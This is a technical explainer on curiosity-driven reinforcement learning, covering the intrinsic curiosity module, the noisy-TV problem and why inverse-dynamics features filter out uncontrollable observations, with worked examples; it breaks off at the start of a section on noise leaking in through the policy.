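# Inverse-dynamics features as a filter for uncontrollable observations in curiosity-driven reinforcement learning

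## Curiosity rewards and the problem of unpredictable observations

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning trains software agents to explore by rewarding them for encountering things they cannot yet predict, so they keep searching even when their task gives no feedback. The main weakness of this approach is randomness, because an agent rewarded for wrong predictions can collect reward forever from a source that no model could predict. One proposed solution is to have the agent predict inverse-dynamics features instead of the raw image. These features are a compressed description of what the agent sees, and a neural network learns them in a way that should leave out whatever the agent cannot affect. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used them this way in the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which they introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*.

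### Agents, returns and sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ, for instance one frame of a video game, and picks an action aₜ, such as "turn left". The environment responds with a new observation xₜ₊₁ and a number, the reward rₜ. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action for each observation. (Many papers write s, for "state", where the agent really has only an observation. The difference matters when part of the world is hidden from view.)

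Learning means changing the policy so that it earns more reward over the long run. The usual measure of "the long run" is the discounted return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A source that pays a constant amount c at every step, forever, has a return of c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at the same discount.

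An agent learns which behaviour is good or bad only through its reward, and in many tasks that reward is sparse, meaning it is almost always zero. In one of Pathak and colleagues' test tasks, based on the shooting game Doom, the agent walks through nine rooms joined by corridors. It gets +1 when it finds a vest and nothing otherwise. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, and the episode ends after 2,100. Until the agent first finds the vest, every policy it tries scores zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking them.

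A designer could write a denser reward by hand, with points for each step in the right direction, but that takes knowledge of the solution and new work for each task. The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself at every step. The reward that comes with the task is then the extrinsic one, and the agent maximises a weighted sum. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write it as

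rₜ = rₜᵉ + βrₜⁱ

with β setting how much the agent's own reward counts. The addition can make the difference between learning and not learning. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in another nine-room maze with a single reward at the goal. Agents with only that reward never found the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically ended up reaching it every time.

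### Prediction error as a reward

The curiosity reward in question is prediction error. Alongside its policy the agent trains a forward model f, a network that takes the current observation and the action and outputs a guess at what comes next. In the simplest version the guess is an image, and the intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the guessed pixels and the real ones:

rⁱ = ‖x′ − f(x, a)‖²

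Here x′ is the next observation. The forward model trains on whatever the agent encounters, so its error shrinks in places the agent has visited often and stays large in places it has rarely visited. The agent therefore receives more reward for leaving familiar rooms, and the reward for each new room fades as the model learns to predict what the agent observes there.

The scheme goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1990. He pointed out its weakness in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). In a world with randomness, the controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and collect reward there, although its model cannot be expected to improve. He later wrote in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that the 1990 design had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error is about to improve.

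Two lines of algebra show where the assumption breaks. Let μ be the average of all the next observations that could follow x and a, each weighted by its probability. For any prediction f, the expected reward splits in two, because deviations from an average cancel out:

E‖x′ − f‖² = ‖μ − f‖² + E‖x′ − μ‖²

and for a perfect model, f = μ: E‖x′ − f‖² = E‖x′ − μ‖² > 0 whenever x′ is random.

The first term is the model's own error, which more data can drive to zero. The second, called the irreducible error, is the spread of the outcomes themselves, which does not depend on f. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) likewise note in *Curiosity-Critic* that a model trained to minimise squared error converges to the conditional mean, leaving an "irreducible noise floor". The first term is usually called epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from lack of knowledge, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, because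 it comes from chance.

Even a perfect prediction model can produce a large curiosity reward when observations are random. Pathak and colleagues shrank each game frame to 42 by 42 grey pixels. Suppose each pixel in such a frame were independently black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The best possible prediction would be uniform mid-grey, which misses each of the 1,764 pixels by one half. The summed squared error, and so the reward, would be 1,764 × ¼ = 441 at every step, compared with zero in a corridor that the model has fully learned.

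Even a small curiosity reward can draw the agent to noise if the reward never fades. Suppose a new room gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, and the reward halves with each later visit. The total from all visits can never exceed 2. A source of noise that gives 0.1 per step has a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximises its return correctly will choose the noise, so a better reinforcement learning algorithm makes the problem worse, if anything.

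Changing the error measure does not solve the problem either. Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Squared error corresponds to the special case in which the model predicts a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance. They note that even with a perfect model, the average surprisal of a random transition equals its entropy, so the agent seeks the transitions with the highest entropy.

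They add that the two terms are not cleanly separate, because a weak learning algorithm, a model class that is too small, or a partial view of the world can produce error that never goes away, even when nothing random is happening. The digits of π are an extreme case, which Schmidhuber's 2008 paper uses to make a related point. A short program generates all of them, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a window of earlier digits will do no better than guessing. A curious agent with such a learner would find a screen that displays π as rewarding as one that displays dice rolls. Whether an error traps an agent therefore depends on the agent's model as well as on whether the world makes the error strictly irreducible.

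Schmidhuber's own remedy in 1991 was to reward improvement in the model instead of its error, since a model does not improve on pure noise. Pathak and colleagues knew of this remedy but did not use it because, they wrote in 2017, there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the model has to predict.

### Noisy televisions and moving leaves

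The standard illustration of the trap is the noisy TV, which began as a plain screen. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, compares an agent that always stays in the dark with one that sits in front of a screen full of white noise. The first agent's data are perfectly predictable and the second's can't be predicted or compressed, but he counts both as boring because neither agent has anything left to learn. A prediction-error reward soon falls to zero in the dark room, as it should, but stays high in front of the screen. Pathak and colleagues changed the screen to a television and added the example of an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model and the pixel location of each leaf is even harder to predict, so the error stays high and the agent stays interested, even though the leaves are irrelevant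 to anything it might do. Pathak and colleagues call this an "artificial curiosity trap".

Hou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noisy TV. In the first, the TV is already on and the picture changes at random whatever the agent does. They call this state noise, though "uncontrollable noise" is a plainer name. In the second, which they call action-triggered noise, the agent holds a remote control and the picture changes at random when it presses the button. Papers do not always specify the kind of noise. Schmidhuber's screen and the leaves are examples of state noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a paper on intrinsic rewards and reward shaping, defines the noisy TV problem in terms of action-triggered noise, as a screen that flips to a random image every time the agent takes a particular action. Burda and colleagues also used action-triggered noise when they ran the thought experiment as a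 real one, adding to their maze a TV and an action that changes the channel.

Noise attracts the agent more strongly when the agent's actions affect whether it sees the noise. Noise that covers the same patch of every frame adds the same expected amount to the pixel-error reward of every action. It favours none of them, but it obscures the small differences that the agent should be learning from. A TV in one room is worse because the agent can choose to stand and face it, even though it cannot influence the picture. With a remote control, the agent can directly increase its reward by repeating one action that brings up a new random image each time. Because that action affects the image, this kind of noise can also pass through a filter built on the agent's actions.

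*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a theoretical result that shows how strong the attraction to unpredictable observations can be. The paper describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display, or it can play, which keeps the display running but leaves the question unanswered. When the agent presses a button, the display shows a digit, which the agent chooses, and a colour, which is decided by a fair coin toss. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

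The reward is surprisal, and the first observation gives two bits of it under either choice. One of those bits is information about the machine if the agent inspects it, but both are noise if the agent plays. At every second step from then on, the running display gives one more bit, from a coin whose odds the agent already knows, while the dark display gives none. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the policies that maximise this reward are exactly the ones that skip the inspection. The environment is artificial, and its forecasts are of raw observations, not learned features. But the proof is about the optimal policies for this reward, with forecasts that already use all the evidence correctly, so neither more training nor a better model would change the outcome.

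Hou and colleagues (2025) still call robust exploration near noisy TVs an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the agent receives only the sum of the two error terms at each step, so early in training, large errors from noise and from ignorance cannot be told apart.

### What a good feature space would keep

If pixels are the wrong thing to predict, something else has to take their place. Pathak and colleagues approach the choice by sorting everything that can change the agent's observations into three classes:

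1. things the agent can control;
2. things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle that another agent is driving;
3. things that it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the moving leaves.

They argue that a good feature space for curiosity should model the first two classes and be unaffected by the third, because an agent has no incentive to know about variation that doesn't affect it. Prediction error in such a space would no longer reward the agent for watching the leaves, however unpredictably they moved.

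The features should sort observations by relevance to the agent, not by predictability. A clock on the wall may be perfectly predictable and still be as irrelevant as moving leaves. Another driver may brake or swerve unpredictably, but the features should still represent the vehicle because a collision would affect the agent. Even features that fully met this requirement would therefore leave some irreducible error in the reward, and an agent using them might seek out traffic. They would still remove the large amount of noise that has nothing to do with the agent, including a television that plays regardless of what the agent does.

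The television with a remote control is harder to classify because the agent controls whether the picture changes but not what it changes to. The television therefore belongs partly to the first class, which the features are supposed to keep.

Obtaining such features is also a practical problem. The three classes describe causes in the world, but the pixels in an image are not labelled by cause. A programmer could pick out the relevant quantities by hand for one game but would have to start again for the next, and intrinsic rewards were meant to avoid that work. Pathak and colleagues instead proposed learning the features by training a network to predict the agent's action from the observations immediately before and after it.

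## How the intrinsic curiosity module is built and trained

The method of learning features by predicting actions came to curiosity research from robotics. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a robot poke objects on a table more than 100,000 times and recorded an image before and after each poke. They trained an inverse model to predict the location, angle and length of each poke from both images. They also trained a forward model to predict the result from the first image and the poke.

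Predicting the second image pixel by pixel was too hard, so the forward model predicted features of it instead. But if the features can change during training and only the prediction error is minimized, the easiest solution is to make every feature zero, because zeros are perfectly predictable. Agrawal and colleagues ruled this out by requiring the inverse model to recover the poke from the same features.

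Their forward model also acted as a regulariser, keeping the inverse model from overfitting a small data set. With 10,000 or 20,000 examples from a simulated version of the task, training both models together worked better than training the inverse model alone. With 100,000 examples, the two methods did about equally well.

Pulkit Agrawal was also the second author of the ICM paper. Pathak and colleagues kept the joint design and used the forward model's error as a reward. The robot had collected its training data by poking at random, whereas a curious agent collects its data with a policy shaped by the module's own rewards.

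### One transition through the module

The module works on one transition at a time: an observation xₜ, an action aₜ and the next observation xₜ₊₁. The encoder φ turns both observations into feature vectors, using the same weights for each. The inverse model receives the two vectors side by side and outputs a probability for every available action. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single transition is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the agent really took:

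Lᴵ = −ln p(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊₁))

The loss is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the action the agent took, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The agent records its own actions, so no human has to label the data.

The forward model receives the first feature vector and the action, and outputs a prediction φ̂(xₜ₊₁) of the second vector. Its loss and the agent's reward are both multiples of the same squared distance:

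Lᶠ = ½‖φ̂(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

rₜⁱ = (η/2)‖φ̂(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The positive number η scales the reward. The inverse model's loss is not part of the reward, so the agent earns nothing extra for actions that are hard to infer. The inverse model affects the reward only by shaping the features the encoder learns.

In the 2017 experiments, each observation consisted of four of the small grey frames (42 by 42 pixels), the current one and the three before it, because a single frame does not show which way things are moving. The encoder has four convolution layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3 cells and moves them two cells at a time, so the grid shrinks from 42 cells a side to 21, 11, 6 and then 3. With 32 numbers per cell, the final grid has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 features, which represent the observation's 7,056 pixel values.

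The inverse model passes the two feature vectors through a layer of 256 units to four outputs, one for each action in the Doom task. The forward model passes one feature vector and the action through a layer of 256 units to predict 288 features.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the encoder had only three features, that η were 10 (the 2017 paper gives no value for it), and that the agent moved left:

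φ(xₜ) = (0.2, 1.0, −0.5)

φ(xₜ₊₁) = (0.6, 0.9, −0.5)

If the inverse model gives "left" a probability of 0.6, its loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Guessing evenly among four actions would give a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the forward model predicts (0.5, 1.1, −0.3), its errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.09, so the forward loss is half that, 0.045, and the reward is 0.45. Once training has reduced each error to a tenth of its size, the same move earns a reward of only 0.0045.

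The reward then goes to the algorithm that trains the policy. In 2017 this was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A3C trains both the policy (the actor) and a critic, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each observation. An action's advantage is the amount by which the outcome exceeded the critic's estimate, and A3C makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

If the critic's estimate of the return is 3.0 before the move and 2.9 after it, then with γ = 0.99 the one-step advantage is 0.45 + 0.99 × 2.9 − 3.0 ≈ 0.32, and the policy becomes more likely to move left there. With the later reward of 0.0045 and the same estimates, the advantage would be about −0.12, making that move less likely. Twenty workers ran this procedure at once, each playing its own copy of the game and updating the policy without waiting for the others.

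The policy network processes frames with its own four convolution layers, followed by a memory layer of 256 units, and does not use the inverse-dynamics features φ. These features therefore filter only the reward, and any noise in the frame still enters the policy network.

### The joint objective

Pathak and colleagues combine the training of all the parts into one objective. The weights of the policy, the inverse model (including the encoder) and the forward model should together minimise

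−λE[Σrₜ] + (1 − β)Lᴵ + βLᶠ

Here β lies between 0 and 1 and weighs the forward loss against the inverse loss. At β = 0 the forward model would not learn, and at β = 1 nothing would tie the features to the agent's actions. The paper uses β = 0.2, which gives the inverse loss four times the weight of the forward loss. In the invented example, the two together come to 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.045 ≈ 0.42. (Hou and colleagues use the letter β for the weight of the intrinsic reward in the agent's total. In ICM, η does that job.)

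The other weight, λ, is 0.1 and sets how much improving the policy counts relative to training the module. Taken literally, the formula would let the forward model lower the total by predicting badly, because the rewards in the first term are the forward model's own errors. Policy-gradient algorithms such as A3C avoid this because they treat each reward as a fixed number, so the first term trains only the policy.

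The exact values of the loss weights β and λ probably matter less than they appear to in the formula. Pathak and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each network parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which determines the direction of the step. Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant, and the division largely cancels it. β and λ should therefore make little difference to a network that learns from only one of the losses. β can matter in the encoder if the gradients of both losses reach it.

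Later work has mostly kept β = 0.2. For example, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which tests curiosity rewards on a simulated zebrafish, trains ICM on βLᶠ + (1 − β)Lᴵ with this value, but uses squared error instead of cross-entropy for the inverse loss.

### Whether the forward loss trains the encoder

If the gradient of the forward loss reaches the encoder, training can reduce the loss by improving the forward model's prediction or by making the features easier to predict. In the extreme case, the encoder outputs the same vector for every observation, and the forward loss is zero.

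The inverse loss discourages that extreme. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) gives the argument for continuous actions. A constant encoder hands the inverse model the same input every time, so the model can do no better than output the average action. Doing better requires features that carry information about the action. The same reasoning applies to cross-entropy. With constant features and four equally frequent actions, the inverse loss cannot fall below 1.39, whereas an encoder whose features help identify the action will achieve a lower loss.

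A milder version of the problem remains. Suppose the encoder halves all its features and the inverse model doubles the weights it applies to them. The predicted actions and the inverse loss stay the same. The forward model can then halve its predictions too, which cuts its squared error, and with it the curiosity reward, to a quarter. The joint loss falls although the agent has learned nothing about its world. Training on the joint loss pushes the encoder to reduce the same error that the policy is trained to increase.

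Letting the forward-loss gradient reach the encoder may also help, because it pushes out features that carry random noise and do not help identify the action. Such features raise the forward loss without lowering the inverse loss. Without that gradient, the inverse loss still does not reward these features, but the forward loss cannot remove any noise that the random initial weights let through. The drawback is that the same pressure acts on anything hard to predict, including parts of the world that a curious agent ought to explore.

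The 2017 paper is ambiguous about whether the forward loss trains the encoder. Pathak and colleagues introduce the forward loss as training only the forward model's weights, and they describe the features as the product of the inverse task. But their final objective minimises the sum of the losses over all the weights, including the encoder's, so as written, the forward loss does train the encoder. They also write that they "jointly optimize" the forward and inverse losses, and they mention no step that would block the gradient.

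In the code for the 2018 study by Burda and colleagues, the encoder learns from the inverse loss alone. The file *dynamics.py* applies a stop-gradient operation to both the forward model's input features and its target features. This operation passes numbers forward but blocks the training signal on its way back, so the forward loss doesn't train the encoder.

Later libraries also differ. ALF, a reinforcement learning library, cuts the same two paths, while the documentation for Ray, another library, describes one optimiser for the encoder, the inverse model and the forward model, with a common loss weighted by β, as in the 2017 equation. Two papers that report results for "ICM" may therefore use encoders trained on different losses.

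### Scaling up in 2018

Burda and colleagues wanted to run curious agents in 54 environments while changing few settings between them. The 2017 code needed some adjustment even for two games, and its instructions include changing two constants before training on Super Mario Bros. Most of their 2018 changes were meant to keep the reward and the training steady.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" replaced A3C with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. The researchers had found that PPO needed little tuning. In most experiments they ran 128 copies of the environment in parallel and collected 128 steps from each, so a batch held 16,384 transitions. Larger batches made training much more stable, and one Mario experiment used 2,048 copies. The observations were also larger, at four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels,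 and the encoder produced 512 features instead of 288.

The study also normalised almost every quantity that passes through the system:

- **Observations.** A random agent first played for 10,000 steps. The mean and standard deviation of what it saw then served to rescale all later observations, so that the untrained encoder would not produce features with hardly any variation.
- **Rewards.** They divided the rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted return, which helps the critic to keep up as the errors shrink.
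- **Advantages.** Within each batch they rescaled the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **Features.** In the maze experiments and the tests of transfer between Mario levels, they added batch normalisation to the encoder. This rescales the outputs of a layer across a batch, and it kept the size of the prediction error consistent relative to the task's own reward.

Reward normalisation matters because the scale of the curiosity reward is arbitrary. The 2017 formula takes half the sum of the squared errors, while *dynamics.py* takes their mean. For 288 features, the first is 144 times the second, so a value of η that works in one program may not work in another. Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation removes any such constant factor.

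Normalizing the intrinsic reward by its running standard deviation also helps when the reward's scale changes during training. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019), a paper on switching between curiosity and the task, tried multiplying the intrinsic reward by fixed factors from 0.001 to 1, but none worked well because the scale drifted. Normalizing by the running standard deviation, combined with a matching adjustment of the task reward, worked best for every curiosity method in the paper.

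The baseline version of ICM in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) still normalises its reward with running statistics, but uses a simpler method for observations, rescaling them by their minimum and maximum. *RLeXplore* (2024), a study of such implementation details, found that running statistics were generally the better choice for observations too, but it does not name ICM among the methods with large gains. Its explanation applies to methods that use fixed random networks, whose outputs may carry very little information if the input is badly scaled. ICM's encoder is less prone to this problem because it can adapt to its input during training.

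When Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, they also hid the signal that a game had ended, so that dying was a transition like any other. A study of pure curiosity has to exclude this signal because it can reveal what the task rewards. In some Atari games, an agent whose only reward is +1 for every step it stays alive will reach a high score.

### Compact, sufficient and stable features

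Burda and colleagues also name three properties that a feature space needs if prediction errors in it are to make a good reward. Features should be compact, with few dimensions and no irrelevant detail, so that the forward model can learn them. They should be sufficient, containing everything important, because the agent gets no reward for discovering things that the features leave out. They should also be stable, so that the same observation keeps the same features throughout training.

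The study compared four kinds of features. Besides raw pixels and inverse-dynamics features, it used random features, from an encoder that keeps its random initial weights forever, and the features of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Burda and colleagues rate them as follows:

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
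| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| VAE features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |

These judgements are based on each method's design, not on measurements, and none of the four methods gets a "yes" in every column. Inverse-dynamics features get a "maybe" because they may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

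Inverse-dynamics features are unstable because the encoder starts from random weights and keeps changing for as long as the inverse model trains. Any prediction-error reward changes as the forward model improves, but this one also changes with the encoder. The training data shift too, because the reward leads the agent to new places, where it collects new transitions and the inverse model may have to use different visual cues to predict the agent's actions.

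A familiar transition can therefore become rewarding again. In the invented example, practice had brought the forward model's prediction to (0.59, 0.92, −0.48), close to the true features (0.6, 0.9, −0.5), and the reward had fallen to 0.0045. Suppose that nothing in the room changes, but an update to the encoder moves the features of the same observation to (0.8, 0.7, −0.5), and the forward model has not yet adjusted its prediction. The squared error rises to about 0.093 and the reward to 0.46, slightly above its value when the move was new.

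Stopping the gradient of the forward loss at the encoder does not prevent prediction error from rising in familiar places, because the inverse loss still changes the encoder. Reward normalisation does not fix the problem either. It divides all current rewards by the same number, so it can correct a general drift in their size but not a rise in error confined to one familiar room.

Burda and colleagues considered solving this by training the encoder first and then freezing it, but saw no good way to get the data. The encoder would need observations from all over the environment. An agent that acts at random mostly sees the area around its starting point, so collecting a representative sample would require an agent that already explores well.

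## What predicting actions makes the features keep and ignore

The encoder learns its features by being trained with an inverse model to predict the agent's action from the observation x before it and the observation x′ after it. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability of each action given x and x′. Features are therefore sufficient if they preserve these probabilities, and anything in the image that never changes them doesn't help the inverse model.

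### The best possible inverse model

The true probability follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy takes action a after observing x, and let P(x′ | x, a) be the probability that x′ then follows. The best possible inverse model outputs

p(a | x, x′) = π(a | x) P(x′ | x, a) / Σ_b π(b | x) P(x′ | x, b)

where the sum runs over every available action b. The numerator is the chance that the agent takes action a and then observes x′. The denominator is the chance that it observes x′ at all.

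Suppose the Doom agent, which can move forward, left or right or do nothing, is standing against a wall. Its policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.6, "nothing" 0.1, and the other two 0.15 each. If the view shifts in a way that only a move to the left produces, the inverse model can identify the action with certainty. If the view stays the same, the agent either pushed against the wall or did nothing. The images fit both actions equally well, so their probabilities depend only on the policy: "forward" gets 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and "nothing" gets 0.14. If the policy chose these two actions in a different ratio, the correct prediction for the same two images would change.

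*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the general point that the exact inverse model depends on both what each action does and how often the data-collecting policy takes it. Averaged over everything that could follow x, the model's predicted action probabilities equal the policy's own action probabilities at x.

### Why independent noise cancels

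The state of the world can be split into two parts. One part, s, contains what the agent's actions move and whatever affects those movements. The other part, e, evolves by itself. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) formally modeled such worlds in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, and illustrated the model with an agent walking past a pond in a park. The agent's position on the path is s, which they call the endogenous state. The ducks, ripples and changing sunlight make up e, the exogenous state.

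The split requires the transition probability to factor:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · U(e′ | e)

The action does not appear in U, and e does not appear in T. The model also requires that no two states of the world can produce the same observation, so an ideal observer could determine both s and e from the image. This excludes cases where a passer-by hides the agent from the camera.

Let q(x′ | s′, e′) be the probability that the new state of the world produces the image x′. Substituting all this into Bayes' theorem gives

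p(a | x, x′) = π(a | x) T(s′ | s, a) U(e′ | e) q(x′ | s′, e′) / Σ_b π(b | x) T(s′ | s, b) U(e′ | e) q(x′ | s′, e′)

U and q are the same for every action, so they cancel:

p(a | x, x′) = π(a | x) T(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | x) T(s′ | s, b)

For instance, if a television shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures, the picture's probability of 1/1,000 multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so the answer stays the same.

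The noise can now enter only through π(a | x). If the policy ignores the noise, so that π(a | x) = π(a | s), the best prediction of the action depends only on s and s′. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* for an inverse model that predicts the first action from two observations any number of steps apart. ICM uses the one-step case.

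The proof holds for any U that the agent's actions do not affect, so the cancellation covers white noise, a film with a plot and a perfectly regular clock. The features therefore filter observations by relevance to the agent's actions rather than by predictability, as Pathak and colleagues wanted. The cancellation does not cover a television with a remote control, because the agent's actions then affect U.

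Some things affect the agent but are outside its control, such as another driver's vehicle. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) separates these from irrelevant things by dividing the state into a controllable part y, an uncontrollable part w that influences y, and an irrelevant part e. The transition probability of w cancels just as that of e does, but w itself remains in T(y′ | y, w, a). For example, suppose a moving walkway carries the agent one step to the right when it is running. If the agent's position has not changed, the agent stepped left if the walkway was running and stood still if it was off. The inverse model can't distinguish these actions without information about the walkway, so the features should include it. Predicting actions gives no such reason to include an uncontrollable thing that matters to the agent but never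 helps identify an action.

### Noise that training leaves behind

The cancellation shows that features without the noise are good enough, but not that features with the noise are any worse. Descriptions of ICM often overlook this distinction. Pathak and colleagues argue that the feature space has "no incentive" to encode what the agent's actions do not influence, and conclude that the agent will receive no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states and that its exploration will be robust to distractors. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, likewise states that the inverse model "filters out" moving clouds and flickering backgrounds. Burda and colleagues are more careful, saying only that the features should "in principle" be invariant to certain kinds of noise.

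Lamb and colleagues point out that an encoder could simply output the whole image, φ(x) = x. The inverse model would then have all the available evidence and could reach the lowest possible loss. But prediction error in that feature space is pixel error, which has every problem the features were supposed to solve. An encoder that keeps only s can reach the same loss, and so can one that keeps s along with any amount of noise.

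In practice, the information the features keep depends on the initial weights and the path training takes. The initial weights are random, and a random network preserves much of the information in the image. Burda and colleagues found that curious agents using random features outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents using inverse-dynamics features. A random network that preserves this much about the game will also preserve uncontrollable changes, such as a flickering screen.

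Training reduces the influence of noise on the predicted action, but it can leave the noise in the features. Suppose one feature equals c·e, where e is +1 when a random light is on and −1 when it is off, and the inverse model multiplies this feature by a weight w. Only the product wc affects the predicted action. A light that is unrelated to the action can only disturb the prediction, so the loss is lowest when wc = 0, and gradient descent can get there by shrinking either number. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, which, for small steps, keeps w² − c² constant. Starting from w = 0.1 and c = 1, training ends at w = 0 and c ≈ 0.995, so the light no longer affects the prediction but remains in the features at almost full strength. Starting from w = 1 and c = 0.1, the light would instead vanish from the features. Adam gives the two numbers steps of roughly equal size, so in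 the first case it would leave c near 0.9.

The inverse loss is now at its minimum, but the curiosity reward is not. The forward model's best prediction of the light's next value is zero, so its squared error from this feature is c² ≈ 0.99 at every step. With η = 10, as in the earlier invented example, the agent receives a reward of about 4.95 per step from the light indefinitely, compared with 0.0045 for the familiar move in that example. Even if only a tenth of the light's amplitude survived in the features, the reward would be 0.05, still eleven times that of the familiar move. If the light hangs in one particular room, the agent has a reason to stay there.

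The design of the 2017 encoder may make such leftovers more likely. Its convolution layers apply the same filters across the image, so a filter that responds to wall edges, which helps to detect a turn, also responds to edges on a screen. To keep the screen out of the features, the encoder would have to learn to tell the two kinds of edge apart. The inverse model can instead put small weights on the affected features, and the inverse loss does not favour either solution.

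### What would remove it

Bastankhah and colleagues define the two requirements separately. A representation is sufficient if it preserves everything needed for the prediction, and minimal if it also gives two states the same features whenever the best prediction is the same for both. Their work predicts which skill the agent was carrying out, but the definition also applies to single actions. The inverse loss enforces only sufficiency, so minimality has to come from something else.

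An information bottleneck limits how much information the features can carry. Lamb and colleagues analyse an ideal version that considers all the encoders that minimise the inverse loss and picks the one with the fewest distinct outputs. Under their assumptions, that encoder recovers exactly s. Their practical algorithm, AC-State, approximates this with two standard techniques: a penalty on the information that the features carry about the image, and vector quantisation, which replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry in a finite codebook.

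The size of AC-State's codebook affects how much it explores and how accurately it learns transitions. In one test, the agent controlled a figure in one of nine mazes while figures in the other eight moved at random, and the agent's maze had 68 states to discover. With 80 codebook entries, AC-State explored all 68 states and learned their transitions without error. With 50 entries, it explored 80.9% of them and its transition error rose to 25.4%. Lamb and colleagues trained these maze encoders without weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain why the encoders ignored the other eight figures. ICM has no comparable limit on its 288 continuous features.

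Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The inverse loss restores weights that help to identify actions, but not a weight like c in the example. A decay of 0.01% per step would halve c in about 6,900 steps. However, decay cannot remove noise that reaches the features through filters that the inverse model also needs for something else. Batch normalisation can also undo the effect of decay, because it scales small outputs back up.

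The third possibility is that the forward loss also trains the encoder. With β = 0.2, the leftover light adds 0.2 × ½ × 0.99 ≈ 0.1 to the joint loss, and the encoder can remove all of this by dropping the light. Ivashkov and colleagues tested this combination of losses on images of coloured dots. In one version, the actions controlled one dot while another moved at random. Although the encoder had 64 features, nearly all their variation lay in two directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. In a harder version with six controllable dimensions and a random dot, the features varied in six directions.

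Another test used a triangle that could move and turn. When the actions controlled its rotation as well as its position, a decoder could redraw it sharply from the features. When the rotation was random, the decoder produced a blob, the average over all orientations. The features therefore encoded the triangle's orientation only when the actions controlled its rotation.

The forward loss removes only hard-to-predict information from the features. A wall clock could remain in them without raising the loss, but it gives the agent no reward if the forward model predicts it well. In implementations that stop the forward loss's gradient from reaching the encoder, the loss can't remove anything from the features.

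Features can also lose noise without any step designed to remove it. Bastankhah and colleagues trained agents with METRA, a method for learning distinguishable skills, and added random dimensions to the agents' observations. The learned features varied roughly a thousand times more with the relevant dimensions than with the random ones, and they still ignored the noise with larger networks. METRA's objective is different from ICM's, so this shows only that leftover noise is not inevitable.

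Two results with one-step inverse models are closer to ICM. Efroni and colleagues added 100 dimensions of noise to a small exploration problem and measured how well learned features distinguished its true states. Accuracy fell mildly for inverse dynamics but steeply for a method that learns to tell real transitions from fake ones. Lamb and colleagues filmed a robot arm making about 14,000 random moves beside a television and flashing lights, then trained a decoder to redraw the picture from the features. The one-step inverse model dropped the distractions, whereas an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, kept them. Their evaluation treated the features as a discrete set of states, a more restrictive format than ICM's. These results suggest that the inverse loss removes much of the noise in simple settings, but neither test rewarded an agent for the noise that remained.

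### How noise leaks in through the policy

The noise has been useless to the inverse model so far, but it becomes useful if the agent's choices depend on it, because π(a | x) then still contains e after everything else cancels.

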